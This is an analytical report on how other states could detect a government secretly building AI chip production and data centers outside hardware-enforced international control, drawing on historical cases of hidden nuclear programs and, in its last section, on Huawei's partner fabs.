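# How outsiders could detect a state secretly rebuilding AI computing power outside shared control

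## What a state would have to build, and what each step exposes

Training the most capable AI systems takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for months, and most proposals for international limits on AI try to control those chips. Some would build the control into the hardware, so that a chip runs only while several governments, or bodies acting for them, continue to consent. *Governed compute* means AI chips of this kind, which a state can use at scale only under rules or permissions that no single state controls. A *keyholder* is a party whose consent is required for the chips to run. A *covert rebuild* is a state's hidden effort to obtain AI chips and data centers outside shared control. A state in the arrangement that tried this would need factories or smugglers, buildings, electricity and a great many people, and the other keyholders would have strong reasons to watch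 for all of them.

The most detailed design for a governed chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). A tamper-proof enclosure holds each AI chip, its memory and a second processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the second processor, which can check the work against a set of rules. Power to change the rules can belong to the chip's owner, to a quorum of states, or to something in between, and in one version a large new training run needs the approval of several states. The second processor must also install an update at fixed intervals, every three months in the paper's example, or it blocks the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that updates can arrive by any channel, so the scheme also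 works for chips with no internet connection. Breaking into the enclosure triggers a mechanism that wipes the chip's secret keys and may also burn out its circuits.

Nobody can buy such a chip yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and still needing considerable research. The closest legal step is the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require some way to check where exported AI chips are. In mid-November 2026 Congress was still considering adding it to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But a location check would only help one government find its exports, and would not give other states a veto. Because no compute is under shared control yet, there are no cases of a state secretly rebuilding outside it.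 The evidence has to come from related cases, such as secret weapons programs and China's efforts to make or obtain chips under American export controls.

Outsiders have a chance of detecting a rebuild because it is slow. A state can leave an ordinary arms control treaty by sending a letter, but if it left shared control of AI compute that way, its chips would stop working when they didn't receive their next update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, concede that a state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by going back to making unlocked chips, but write that this "would give others a chance to react". They add that no state today has the whole supply chain for frontier chips within its borders.

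### Three sources of ungoverned chips

The quickest way for a state to get ungoverned chips is to leave some of the chips it already has out of its declaration. Ordinary AI chips would already be widespread when any agreement began. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and expect very high coverage, since a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. They also acknowledge that a government can press companies to falsify records, and that it would be very hard to prove that a state has no secret data centers.

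*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million or so to China, and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further investigation would leave roughly a million chips unexplained, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would be ten times as large as a facility they already consider difficult to conceal. Epoch AI had located far fewer chips than it had traced to owners. It was looking only for large sites, and had found the buildings that house 15 percent of the chips.

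A state can also buy chips through middlemen. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), an announcement from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The underlying report, CNAS (2025), describes commercial traces: overseas shell companies, shipments relabeled as tea or toys, online listings, and a single order for 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips worth $120 million. Under governed compute, new chips would leave the factory locked, so smugglers would be limited to a dwindling supply of older chips unless their buyers could break the locks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rates the security of current AI chips as probably too weak to withstand a state, so diverted governed chips may also be a source of secret computing power.

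Domestic production is the slowest source of new chips, but the only one that can keep growing without foreign sellers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of the size and complexity required. That is plausible for a hidden building, but a state with a declared chip industry could more easily build the factory openly and lie about what it makes or for whom. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections of production lines and a register of the machines on them. A sensible planner would probably combine sources, training staff on held-back or smuggled chips while the factory was being built.

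### From design to data center

Engineers first lay out a new AI chip's circuits in specialized software. The layout then goes onto masks, the stencils for printing it. A *fab*, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, builds up the circuits layer by layer in hundreds of steps. It needs machines that print, etch, coat and inspect, and a constant supply of very pure gases and chemicals. The finest patterns require *EUV lithography*, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it. Koopmanschap and Barten count just three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *Advanced packaging* then joins processor and memory into one AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates both packaging and processor manufacturing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier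 AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent.

The finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into a data center with its own cooling plant and a high-capacity grid connection. Analysts often measure a data center's size in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously and fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters.

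If a state ordered directly from these firms, they would know, and before long so would their governments. To stay secret, it has to buy through intermediaries or build substitutes, which also leaves traces.

| Link | Trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Hiring of chip designers, licenses for design software, orders for masks | Software vendors, former colleagues, insiders |
| Tools and materials | Imports of machines, spare parts and chemicals, often through front companies | Customs services, toolmakers, journalists |
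| Fab | Years of construction, clean rooms, large supplies of power and water | Intelligence services, commercial satellite analysts, contractors |
| Memory and packaging | Memory orders that match no declared product, new packaging lines | Memory makers, keyholders that track production |
| Servers | Bulk orders for boards and networking gear, resale listings | Distributors, journalists |
| Data center | Cooling equipment out of proportion to the building, new substations | Independent research groups, commercial analysts, intelligence services |
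| Power | A heavy load that barely changes between day and night | Grid operators, anyone with access to their data |
| Staff | Researchers who change their habits, technicians on unexplained postings | Rival intelligence services, recruiters, insiders |

The earliest signs of a rebuild tend to be the most ambiguous. A state has to hire lithography engineers and buy vacuum equipment years before it produces a chip, but many legitimate projects do the same. Waste heat and a steady power load point more directly to a working cluster, but they appear only when the chips are already running and the rebuild is nearly over. These signs are also weaker at smaller sites, and satellite searches become unreliable below about 10 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls finding such undeclared "dark compute" a critical challenge for any agreement.

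Every step involves people who could reveal the project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors whom developers had publicly credited on three well-known models, finding 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the crews who built and maintained the data centers. An interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing told them that many people in a company would by default know of a change to an existing chip's mask, because it requires approvals and physical tests. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people who need to know. It would replace programmers and researchers first, and more of the builders and technicians would remain.

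Each kind of observer has evidence the others lack. Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence services would watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behavior, look for unexplained new buildings, and monitor existing industrial plants that could become data centers. Independent research groups such as Epoch AI use permits, company documents and satellite images, which they can publish. Keyholders have the register of governed chips and the record of updates. If a state removed governed chips from known sites, those chips would disappear from the update record within one update period, unless the state kept collecting updates for them as a cover.

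### Signatures and false alarms

A *signature* is an observable trace that a covert rebuild is more likely to leave than ordinary activity is. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if a covert project exists, divided by its probability if none does. The *base rate* is how common covert projects are among all the places or events that an observer could mistake for one. If the base rate is low enough, a covert project can still be unlikely even when the likelihood ratio is high.

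Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. Take 1,000 for simplicity, and suppose that exactly one of them is a covert site. An analyst has a test, built on images and power records, that flags a covert site 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 5 percent of the time. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 18. To update on it, multiply the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio:

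1 : 999 × 18 = 18 : 999, or about 1 : 55

The test flags some 50 innocent sites, so each flagged site has less than a 2 percent chance of being the covert one. A second signature of the same strength would raise that to about 24 percent, and a third to 85 percent, but only if all three were independent. In practice, signatures often overlap. A big cooling plant and a heavy power load have the same cause, so a site with one usually has the other, whatever its purpose.

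Narrowing the list of candidate sites can help more than making the test more accurate. If an informant narrows the search to ten sites, a single flag from the same test gives two-to-one odds that the flagged site is the covert one. Without a tip, the real pool is larger than 1,000, because smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which 137 had been identified in the United States alone. The pool grows quickly if smaller sites are included. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and at 20,000 the analyst's test would raise about a thousand false alarms. These calculations all assume that a covert site exists, which an outsider would not know.

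### Noticing, proving and responding

Secret projects can be compared using three dates. The *first trace* is the earliest date on which an outsider has evidence that came from the project, whether or not anyone understands it. *Confident identification* is the date on which an outside party concludes, on good grounds, what the project is. *Completion* is the date on which the project can first do what its builders wanted. For a rebuild, that means having enough working chips to use at scale, not just a first sample. *Warning time* is the interval between confident identification and completion. It is negative when outsiders identify a project only after it is complete.

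These dates call for some caution. Historians pick out first traces in hindsight, from many reports that looked no different at the time. Intelligence services rarely publish the day they became sure, so the public date of identification may be late. Projects that nobody ever found are missing from the record, so the known cases overstate what searchers can do.

Some of the warning time is also lost before anyone can act. An intelligence service may be sure of a violation but unable to convince its allies, either because the evidence is circumstantial or because sharing it would expose a source. Baker and colleagues treat ambiguous findings as a separate stage, with escalating options: ask for clarification, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary halt, or impose partial penalties. The accused government can also blame a private company for what is found, which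 makes attribution harder. Even an innocent state may struggle to clear itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the obstacles to verification. Finding one building can be enough to show that a hidden program exists, but no number of empty buildings can rule one out. Sanctions, sabotage or a matching build-up come only after these stages, each of which takes months during which construction can continue.

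### How researchers have framed the search

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to catch a violator. The aim is detection that is "early", meaning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that a violation would very probably come to light. Five of the methods need little or no cooperation from the suspect: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper groups these as *national technical means*, a term that more commonly covers only a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals interception. Three more are inspections of data centers, fabs and AI developers, which need the state's permission. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden uses, depend on features in the chips. A state will not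 invite inspectors to a site it is hiding, and chips it makes itself need not report anything, so detecting a covert rebuild would depend mostly on the first five methods. The paper also gives a way to evade each method. A state could evade detection through customs data by making chips locally or using older ones, which is roughly what a covert rebuild would involve.

Baker and colleagues say a verifier has to establish that declared computing work is what its owner says it is and follows the rules, that declared data centers are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. They treat the last as a separate goal, which they call data center detection. A violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so perfect monitoring of known sites achieves little if unknown ones are easy to build.

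For detecting data centers, they treat satellite images, open sources and suppliers' information only as supplements, because a determined state can get around each. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites the main way to find large sites, but their estimate of what satellites can find assumes that nobody is hiding. Baker and colleagues see some value in the weaker methods even against concealment, because evading one can expose a state to another. For example, a state that puts a data center underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and their employees could reveal the project.

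More trusted methods include tamper-proof chips that work only for permitted uses, and records that follow each chip from factory to destruction. Neither works for chips from an undeclared production line, because those chips would be made without the restrictions and left out of the records. That leaves whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Relying on intelligence services has some precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them rather than through its own work.

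## Secret nuclear programs and how they were found

Nuclear weapons programs provide the best record of states hiding large technical projects. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both require industrial plants. Most modern enrichment plants spin uranium gas in cascades, or linked groups of fast centrifuges, to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a separate reprocessing plant extracts it from the used fuel. Like a covert rebuild of AI computing power, these projects need specialists, hard-to-get equipment and large buildings, and they usually take years.

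| Program | Work began | First trace | Confident identification | Public disclosure | Completion | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | 1942, after research from 1939 | About 1940, as fission papers stopped appearing | 1943 at the latest, by Soviet intelligence | August 1945 | July 1945 | About 2 years |
| Iraq's enrichment program | 1980s | Unclear | 1991, after the Gulf War | 1991 | Never | None before the war |
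| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | Possibly the 1990s, through an informant | Mid-2002 | August 2002 (site), December 2002 (purpose) | February 2007 | About 4½ years |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | Some years before 2009 | By summer 2009 | September 2009 | Planned for 2011 | About 2 years |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | About 1997, understood only later | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | August 2007, never operated | 3 to 5 months |
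| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | April 2009 | September 2009, North Korea's own announcement | November 2010 | November 2010 | November 2010, by North Korea's account | None |

Outsiders recognized what Natanz was about a quarter of the way from the start of construction to first operation. They recognized Fordow around halfway through that period, and Al Kibar about 95 percent of the way through. Some of the dates behind these figures are accurate only to within a year, but that error is too small to explain the differences between the sites.

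### The silence of the physics journals

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army officer, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. He knew the field well enough to notice because he had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and had classified everything. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research and build a bomb.

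American physicists had arranged the silence themselves, with some difficulty. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. government's official history of the bomb project, describes an attempt in spring 1939 to stop publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and papers kept coming out for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, mainly because of the work on uranium fission. Secrecy went against the profession's habits, and according to Physics Today (1976), even the physicists most worried about the consequences of their discoveries found it abhorrent. Their silence was more informative as a result, because they would need a strong reason to stop publishing.

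Anyone could have noticed the change in American scientific publishing. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship of all the country's scientific publications, and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Such a general decline is weak evidence of a bomb, since wartime secrecy covered radar and much else. Flyorov had a narrower clue, the disappearance of one topic, but he still could not tell from it how far the Americans had got. The Soviet authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, when spies had confirmed the Western project that the journals had only hinted at. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* describes how the Soviet secret police gathered information on methods of enriching uranium. The gap in the literature outlasted the war. APS News (2024) describes a letter that reached *The Physical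 Review* in April 1946, asking for the release of research withheld from publication.

A covert rebuild might leave a similar gap if specialists in lithography or advanced packaging stopped publishing. I would be harder to read, though.

A drop in published research would be noticeable mainly among university and state-institute researchers, because chip companies already keep their process details secret. A careful state could hide the drop by telling those researchers to keep publishing minor results. The drop would be useful mainly as an early sign. Papers on nuclear fission largely stopped appearing about five years before the first nuclear test.

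### Two buried plants in Iran

Iran began secretly building a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz in 2001, according to Critical Threats, an American research project. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis argues that American intelligence found the site before the exile group usually credited with the discovery, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which named it in August 2002. He relies on a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs, whose sources said American analysts had been growing more suspicious for about a year because of reconnaissance images and procurement information. In about mid-2002 they gave the site's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff then studied commercial satellite photos.

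Lewis thinks someone leaked a version of this information to the exiles, who named the right place but described it as a fuel production site. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published satellite images of Natanz. One of its analysts, Corey Hinderstein, was the first to publicly identify the site as a centrifuge plant.

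The investigation probably began before the images were taken. Lewis cites the journalist Ron Suskind, who wrote that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and the Americans left him in place to identify Khan's customers. If Suskind is right, the United States could have known that Iran was buying centrifuge technology before there was a plant to photograph.

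Other searchers should not count on as much warning as the four and a half years at Natanz, because discovery itself delayed the plant's completion. After the exposure, Iran had to declare the plant and admit inspectors, and it suspended enrichment for part of that time while it negotiated with European governments.

The presence of inspectors at Natanz also changed where American intelligence looked next. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) explains the reasoning. Inspectors would notice if Iran made weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would conclude that it was doing so. Iran's obvious alternative was a second secret plant, so the United States and its allies spent several years looking for one. They found it in a tunnel complex at Fordow, near the city of Qom.

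The tunnels were poor evidence on their own. Brannan judged that the military had dug them for another use, and that Iran had many like them (*Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed*). After the site was disclosed and he knew which tunnel to examine, he used commercial satellite images to date the start of the enrichment plant's construction to between January 2006 and June 2007 (*Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*). Even within Iran's atomic energy organization, only the most senior officials knew about the site, which was on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to the U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*.

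The United States says it watched Fordow for several years before it was sure the site was an enrichment plant. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says it reached high confidence "earlier this year", meaning 2009. The plant's size helped to show its purpose. With room for about 3,000 centrifuges, it was too small to fuel a power reactor, but it could produce roughly enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon a year.

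Not everyone believed this account. IPS's *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) quotes a former American official who had seen a summary of the intelligence and doubted that it contained hard evidence of an enrichment plant. The article also notes that Washington hadn't told the IAEA about the site before Iran did. But according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), what inspectors saw in October 2009 matched extensive design details that several governments had supplied. The inspectors found pipes, cables and mounting pads in place, but no centrifuges. The match supports the claim that the services knew a great deal by the autumn, though it doesn't show when they became sure.

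After American and Israeli forces struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Lewis said he expected Iran to care more about hiding its next steps than about taking them quickly (Salem, 2025, *Iran's nuclear program will value "stealth, not speed," many facilities left standing*). A state that other governments have already caught may accept a slower project to lower its chance of detection.

### A reactor behind false walls

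American intelligence had hints of Syria's reactor for most of a decade but a firm identification for only a few months. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes the sequence. In 2001 officials obtained information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrians, and they then used older material to trace the contacts back to about 1997. By 2003 they judged from the people involved that the dealings were probably nuclear, but they didn't know what the two countries were building or where.

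In 2005 new information led analysts to search satellite images of the Dayr az Zawr region in eastern Syria. They found a large building near the Euphrates, at a place they called Al Kibar. Its exterior was already complete, and the only good older image showed much the same thing. The building had no large electricity supply, no heavy ventilation and no visible cooling system. Syria had put thin walls and a false roof around the reactor hall to hide its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and had run the cooling water through an underground tank.

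Photographs taken on the ground, some from inside the building, settled the matter. Intelligence agencies obtained dozens of them in spring 2007. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and the pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods. Analysts confirmed that the photographs came from that building by matching its windows, doors and a ventilation duct to satellite images. The officials would not say who had supplied the photographs.

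By early August 2007 Syria had finished all the work on its reactor that outsiders could see, and perhaps weeks or months of testing remained. The United States had considered diplomacy backed by the threat of force, but Israel decided on its own to attack and bombed the reactor on September 6. A few months of warning was enough because one air strike could destroy the whole project. A rebuild with chips spread over several data centers would be harder to stop so late.

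The Syrian search also shows the limits of narrowing the list of candidate sites. The tip about the region led analysts to the right building, but they still couldn't tell what it was for. A fab might be just as ambiguous from above before its machines arrive, especially in an industrial district.

### Plants that outsiders missed

Foreign analysts had watched North Korea's Yongbyon complex for years when Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited on November 12, 2010. His hosts took him to a building he had been inside in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for reactor fuel. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from an observation deck at a clean, modern centrifuge hall. He had expected a few small cascades at most. The staff told him that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges and that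 construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit.

Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running, and he thought the schedule surprisingly fast. He calculated that the plant could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea reconfigured it. Analysts had long suspected an enrichment program because of North Korea's dealings with Khan, and in September 2009 the country had told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. But outsiders didn't know the plant's location or scale. An intelligence service may have known more and kept quiet, although Hecker wrote that the facility had gone undetected.

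A new reactor at Yongbyon was easier to spot from above than the enrichment hall because it required a large open pit. The hall went into an existing building, where the main outward change was a renovated exterior. North Korean engineers told Hecker that they had started digging the reactor's foundations on July 31, 2010. *North Korea from 30000 feet* (Hecker and Carlin, 2012) dates the first public satellite image of the reactor to November 4, about three months later. For a state secretly rebuilding AI computing power, the equivalent of the enrichment hall would be an undeclared production line inside a known chip factory.

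Even North Korea's disclosure of the enrichment plant was poorly coordinated. A few days before Hecker's visit, staff at Yongbyon mentioned the plant to another American visitor, Jack Pritchard. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* reports that North Korean foreign ministry officials were surprised that he knew.

Iraq had also used known sites as cover. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s, while the secret program operated in buildings next door. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly succeeded, and that outsiders discovered the program only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards, the UN Security Council gave inspectors powers well beyond their usual ones. Without the war, there is no obvious reason why inspectors would have found the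 program before Iraq built its first bomb.

The IAEA's standard inspection agreement covered only the sites that a state declared. According to Baker, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under such agreements without the agency noticing. The agency also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. Inspectors did better where they had nuclear material to measure. Their first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

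Baker found four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth state was Iraq, after the war. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four.

### Why governments waited to speak

The public usually learned of these projects months or years after intelligence services did. The gap between the tip to the IAEA and a correct public identification was about six months for Natanz. The gap was about a year for Al Kibar and several years for Fordow, counting from the first suspicions.

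Part of the delay came from doubt. An American official quoted by IPS said that in its early stages a site like Fordow "could have multiple uses", so analysts waited until construction left only one. Governments also wanted time to build a case that would convince others. The United States, Britain and France spent the summer of 2009 preparing a joint case on Fordow, which they planned to have ready by the third week of September. They recognized that Iran might declare the plant first, because they had learned that Iran knew the site was no longer secret. Iran did so on September 21, in a short letter to the IAEA, and the three governments had to brief the agency within days. They also hurried to share the evidence with Russia and China, whose support they wanted for sanctions. Keyholders would also have to choose between speaking early with a weak case and waiting, at the risk that the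 state discloses first.

Secrecy about sources can also obscure how a program was found. Lewis believes the exiles kept the credit for Natanz partly because American officials didn't want to reveal how they knew about it. In Syria's case, officials stayed silent mainly for fear of war. They said in 2008 that publicly confirming the Israeli strike might have pushed Syria to retaliate. They briefed 22 members of Congress in September and October 2007 but waited until April 2008 to tell the public, when they judged that the danger had receded and that disclosure might help in nuclear talks with North Korea. The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008) also cites pressure from Congress as a reason for the disclosure.

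Warning time depends partly on who must be convinced. The United States and Israel could act on Syria's Al Kibar reactor without persuading anyone else. If several keyholders had to agree on a response to a covert rebuild, the useful warning would begin only when the last of them accepted the evidence.

### The program that did not exist

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Their evidence included Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which CIA analysts took for centrifuge parts. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the wider conclusion. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that November. By March 2003 they had reported finding no evidence of a revived program, but the United States and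 its allies invaded. After the invasion, an American-led search concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

The tubes had a low likelihood ratio because Iraq would have wanted them for rockets as well as for centrifuges, and it was known to make rockets of that kind. The earlier failure probably made matters worse. Analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991, so they had good reason to suspect concealment, and even an empty site could then look like successful hiding. Anyone looking for hidden data centers in a state that has cheated before faces the same risk.

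American officials were more careful about Syria. At the 2008 briefing they distinguished evidence from assessment, and credited "previous experience" for the added care. They had high confidence that Al Kibar was a reactor, but only medium confidence at the time of the strike that North Koreans were helping to build it. They believed that its plutonium was for weapons, but with low confidence, because they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a bomb. Anyone accusing a state of a covert rebuild would need to separate their claims in the same way. Analysts might be sure that a building was a data center, fairly sure that it held undeclared chips, and much less sure who controlled it.

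### From uranium to chips

Baker studied nuclear verification to find out whether states could check compliance with AI agreements, and was cautiously optimistic. He considers the three objections from nuclear negotiations that are most likely to recur for AI chips: fears for secrets, direct costs, and a lack of legal precedent. He argues that preparation could reduce each to a level that states have accepted before. For example, nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA spent around $150 million on verification in 2022.

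He thinks two preparations matter most. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, so that they could strengthen it when they had the political will. Nuclear inspections developed this way. They first covered research reactors, then all declared facilities. After the discovery of Iraq's secret program came the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit many undeclared places at short notice.

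This is a good argument that states could tolerate inspections of declared chips, but it is less relevant to finding a hidden program. Baker reports that the strongest inspection system, under the Additional Protocol, has no known major failures. He also calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret facilities, since no state is known to have built a secret enrichment plant or reactor while under one. The older system failed repeatedly. Its designers had tended to assume that intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites, but in Iraq they did not. Proposals for AI agreements that rely on intelligence agencies to find undeclared data centers make the same assumption.

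Baker notes an important physical difference, which is that centrifuge plants scatter distinctive uranium particles that inspectors can sample, while he sees no obvious equivalent for AI. This difference matters less for early warning than one might expect, because nuclear material usually enters a plant near the end of the project. Al Kibar had no fuel when Israel bombed it, and Fordow had no uranium when inspectors arrived. In five of the six cases above, neither the first trace nor the identification came from radiation or particles. The exception was Iraq, where uranium particles on the clothing of hostages held at the Tuwaitha nuclear site helped reveal the country's enrichment work in 1991.

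Particles are more useful for proving nuclear work after it has happened. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. A state that emptied an undeclared data center would leave nothing comparable behind, so keyholders might have to find the chips while they were still there, or rely on documents and witnesses.

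Secretly rebuilding chip production should be slower and easier to detect than building a secret centrifuge plant, because fewer suppliers can provide what a state needs. Baker describes uranium sources and nuclear equipment as relatively decentralized, while a few companies control the hardest steps in making advanced chips. Iran and North Korea could buy from Khan's network, but no black-market network sells a working EUV lithography line. A state would have to develop its own, probably by recruiting engineers who had worked for foreign suppliers. Detection becomes harder if the state already has its own toolmakers and fabs when it joins the agreement, because it can then expand production without approaching the foreign companies that would notice.

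Innocent explanations are harder to rule out for chips than for centrifuges. Few buildings contain thousands of centrifuges, and Fordow's small size was a clue to its purpose. A large data center looks much the same whether it serves a shopping website or a secret training run. An agreement could reduce this problem by banning all undeclared AI chips. Investigators would then need to prove only that the chips existed, not what the state wanted them for.

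### Programs nobody has found

The table includes only cases that became public, so it omits any program that stayed secret or that a state quietly abandoned. North Korea may show how long it takes to find what is missing. Baker cites a 2018 investigation whose author described a suspected enrichment site at Kangson as the country's first, predating the hall that Hecker saw.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain hidden. States often want bombs for deterrence or prestige, and a secret bomb provides little of either. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors concealed. But he notes that Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons.

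The first reason applies less well to AI. A state with chips outside shared control might want them for research, cyber operations or military planning, all of which it could do in secret. It might gain more from letting rivals believe that shared control still held. No event like a nuclear test would end the uncertainty, and a successful rebuild could stay undiscovered for longer than a successful bomb program.

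Each discovery also affects how likely it seems that other secret sites exist. After Iran declared Fordow, the IAEA told Iran that the declaration had reduced confidence that there were no other undeclared sites. Iran replied that it had none under construction or in operation. The agency could check the tunnels at Fordow but had no comparable way to check that answer.

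## Huawei's partner fabs: factory construction and front companies

A state that wanted to make its own AI chips would have to build a fab or take one over. The best public evidence of what outsiders would notice comes from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip design company. The United States cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers in 2020, and from 2022 new chip plants went up in Shenzhen under the names of little-known companies. Over about three years, industry groups, journalists and analysts concluded that Huawei was behind many of the plants. Huawei and its backers made little effort to hide the buildings but obscured who controlled them and sometimes what they would make.

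### What a fab looks like from outside

The main part of a fab is its cleanroom, a hall of almost dust-free air where the machines stand. Fans above the ceiling push filtered air down through the hall and out through holes in the floor. The utility floor below is packed with pumps, pipes and power supplies. A tiny vibration can spoil a pattern during printing, so builders sink deep piles and pour thick concrete slabs for the machines. They span the hall with long steel trusses to keep columns out of the way.

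The installations around the cleanroom are more distinctive than the hall itself. Rinsing wafers takes large amounts of ultrapure water, so a fab has its own water purification and wastewater treatment plants. It also needs a constant flow of nitrogen, which a gas supplier often extracts from the air on site in a tall, narrow tower. The construction stages usually follow roughly this order, although builders overlap them to save time.

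| Stage | What an outsider could see | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | Dense piling under a very large rectangle | Heavy industry of some kind |
| Shell | A tall building with long roof trusses and few windows | A cleanroom, perhaps for chips or display panels |
| Utilities | Substation, chillers, water treatment, gas tower and tanks | A chip or display factory |
| Fit-out | Exhaust ducts and scrubbers on the roof, cleanroom contractors on site | A plant that will soon receive machines |
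| Machine delivery | Crates, specialized trucks, technicians from toolmakers | The type of chip, if someone can identify the machines |
| Production | Steady power load, regular chemical deliveries, shift workers | A working fab |

When TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, one of its largest sites, in Taiwan in January 2018, it said the first three phases would have more than 160,000 square meters of cleanroom in total. One phase would have about 27 times the floor area of a data center for 10,000 H100-equivalents, not counting the utility buildings. McKinsey's *Bringing energy efficiency to the fab* (2013) put the power draw of a large fab at up to 100 megawatts, ten times the level below which satellite searches for data centers become unreliable.

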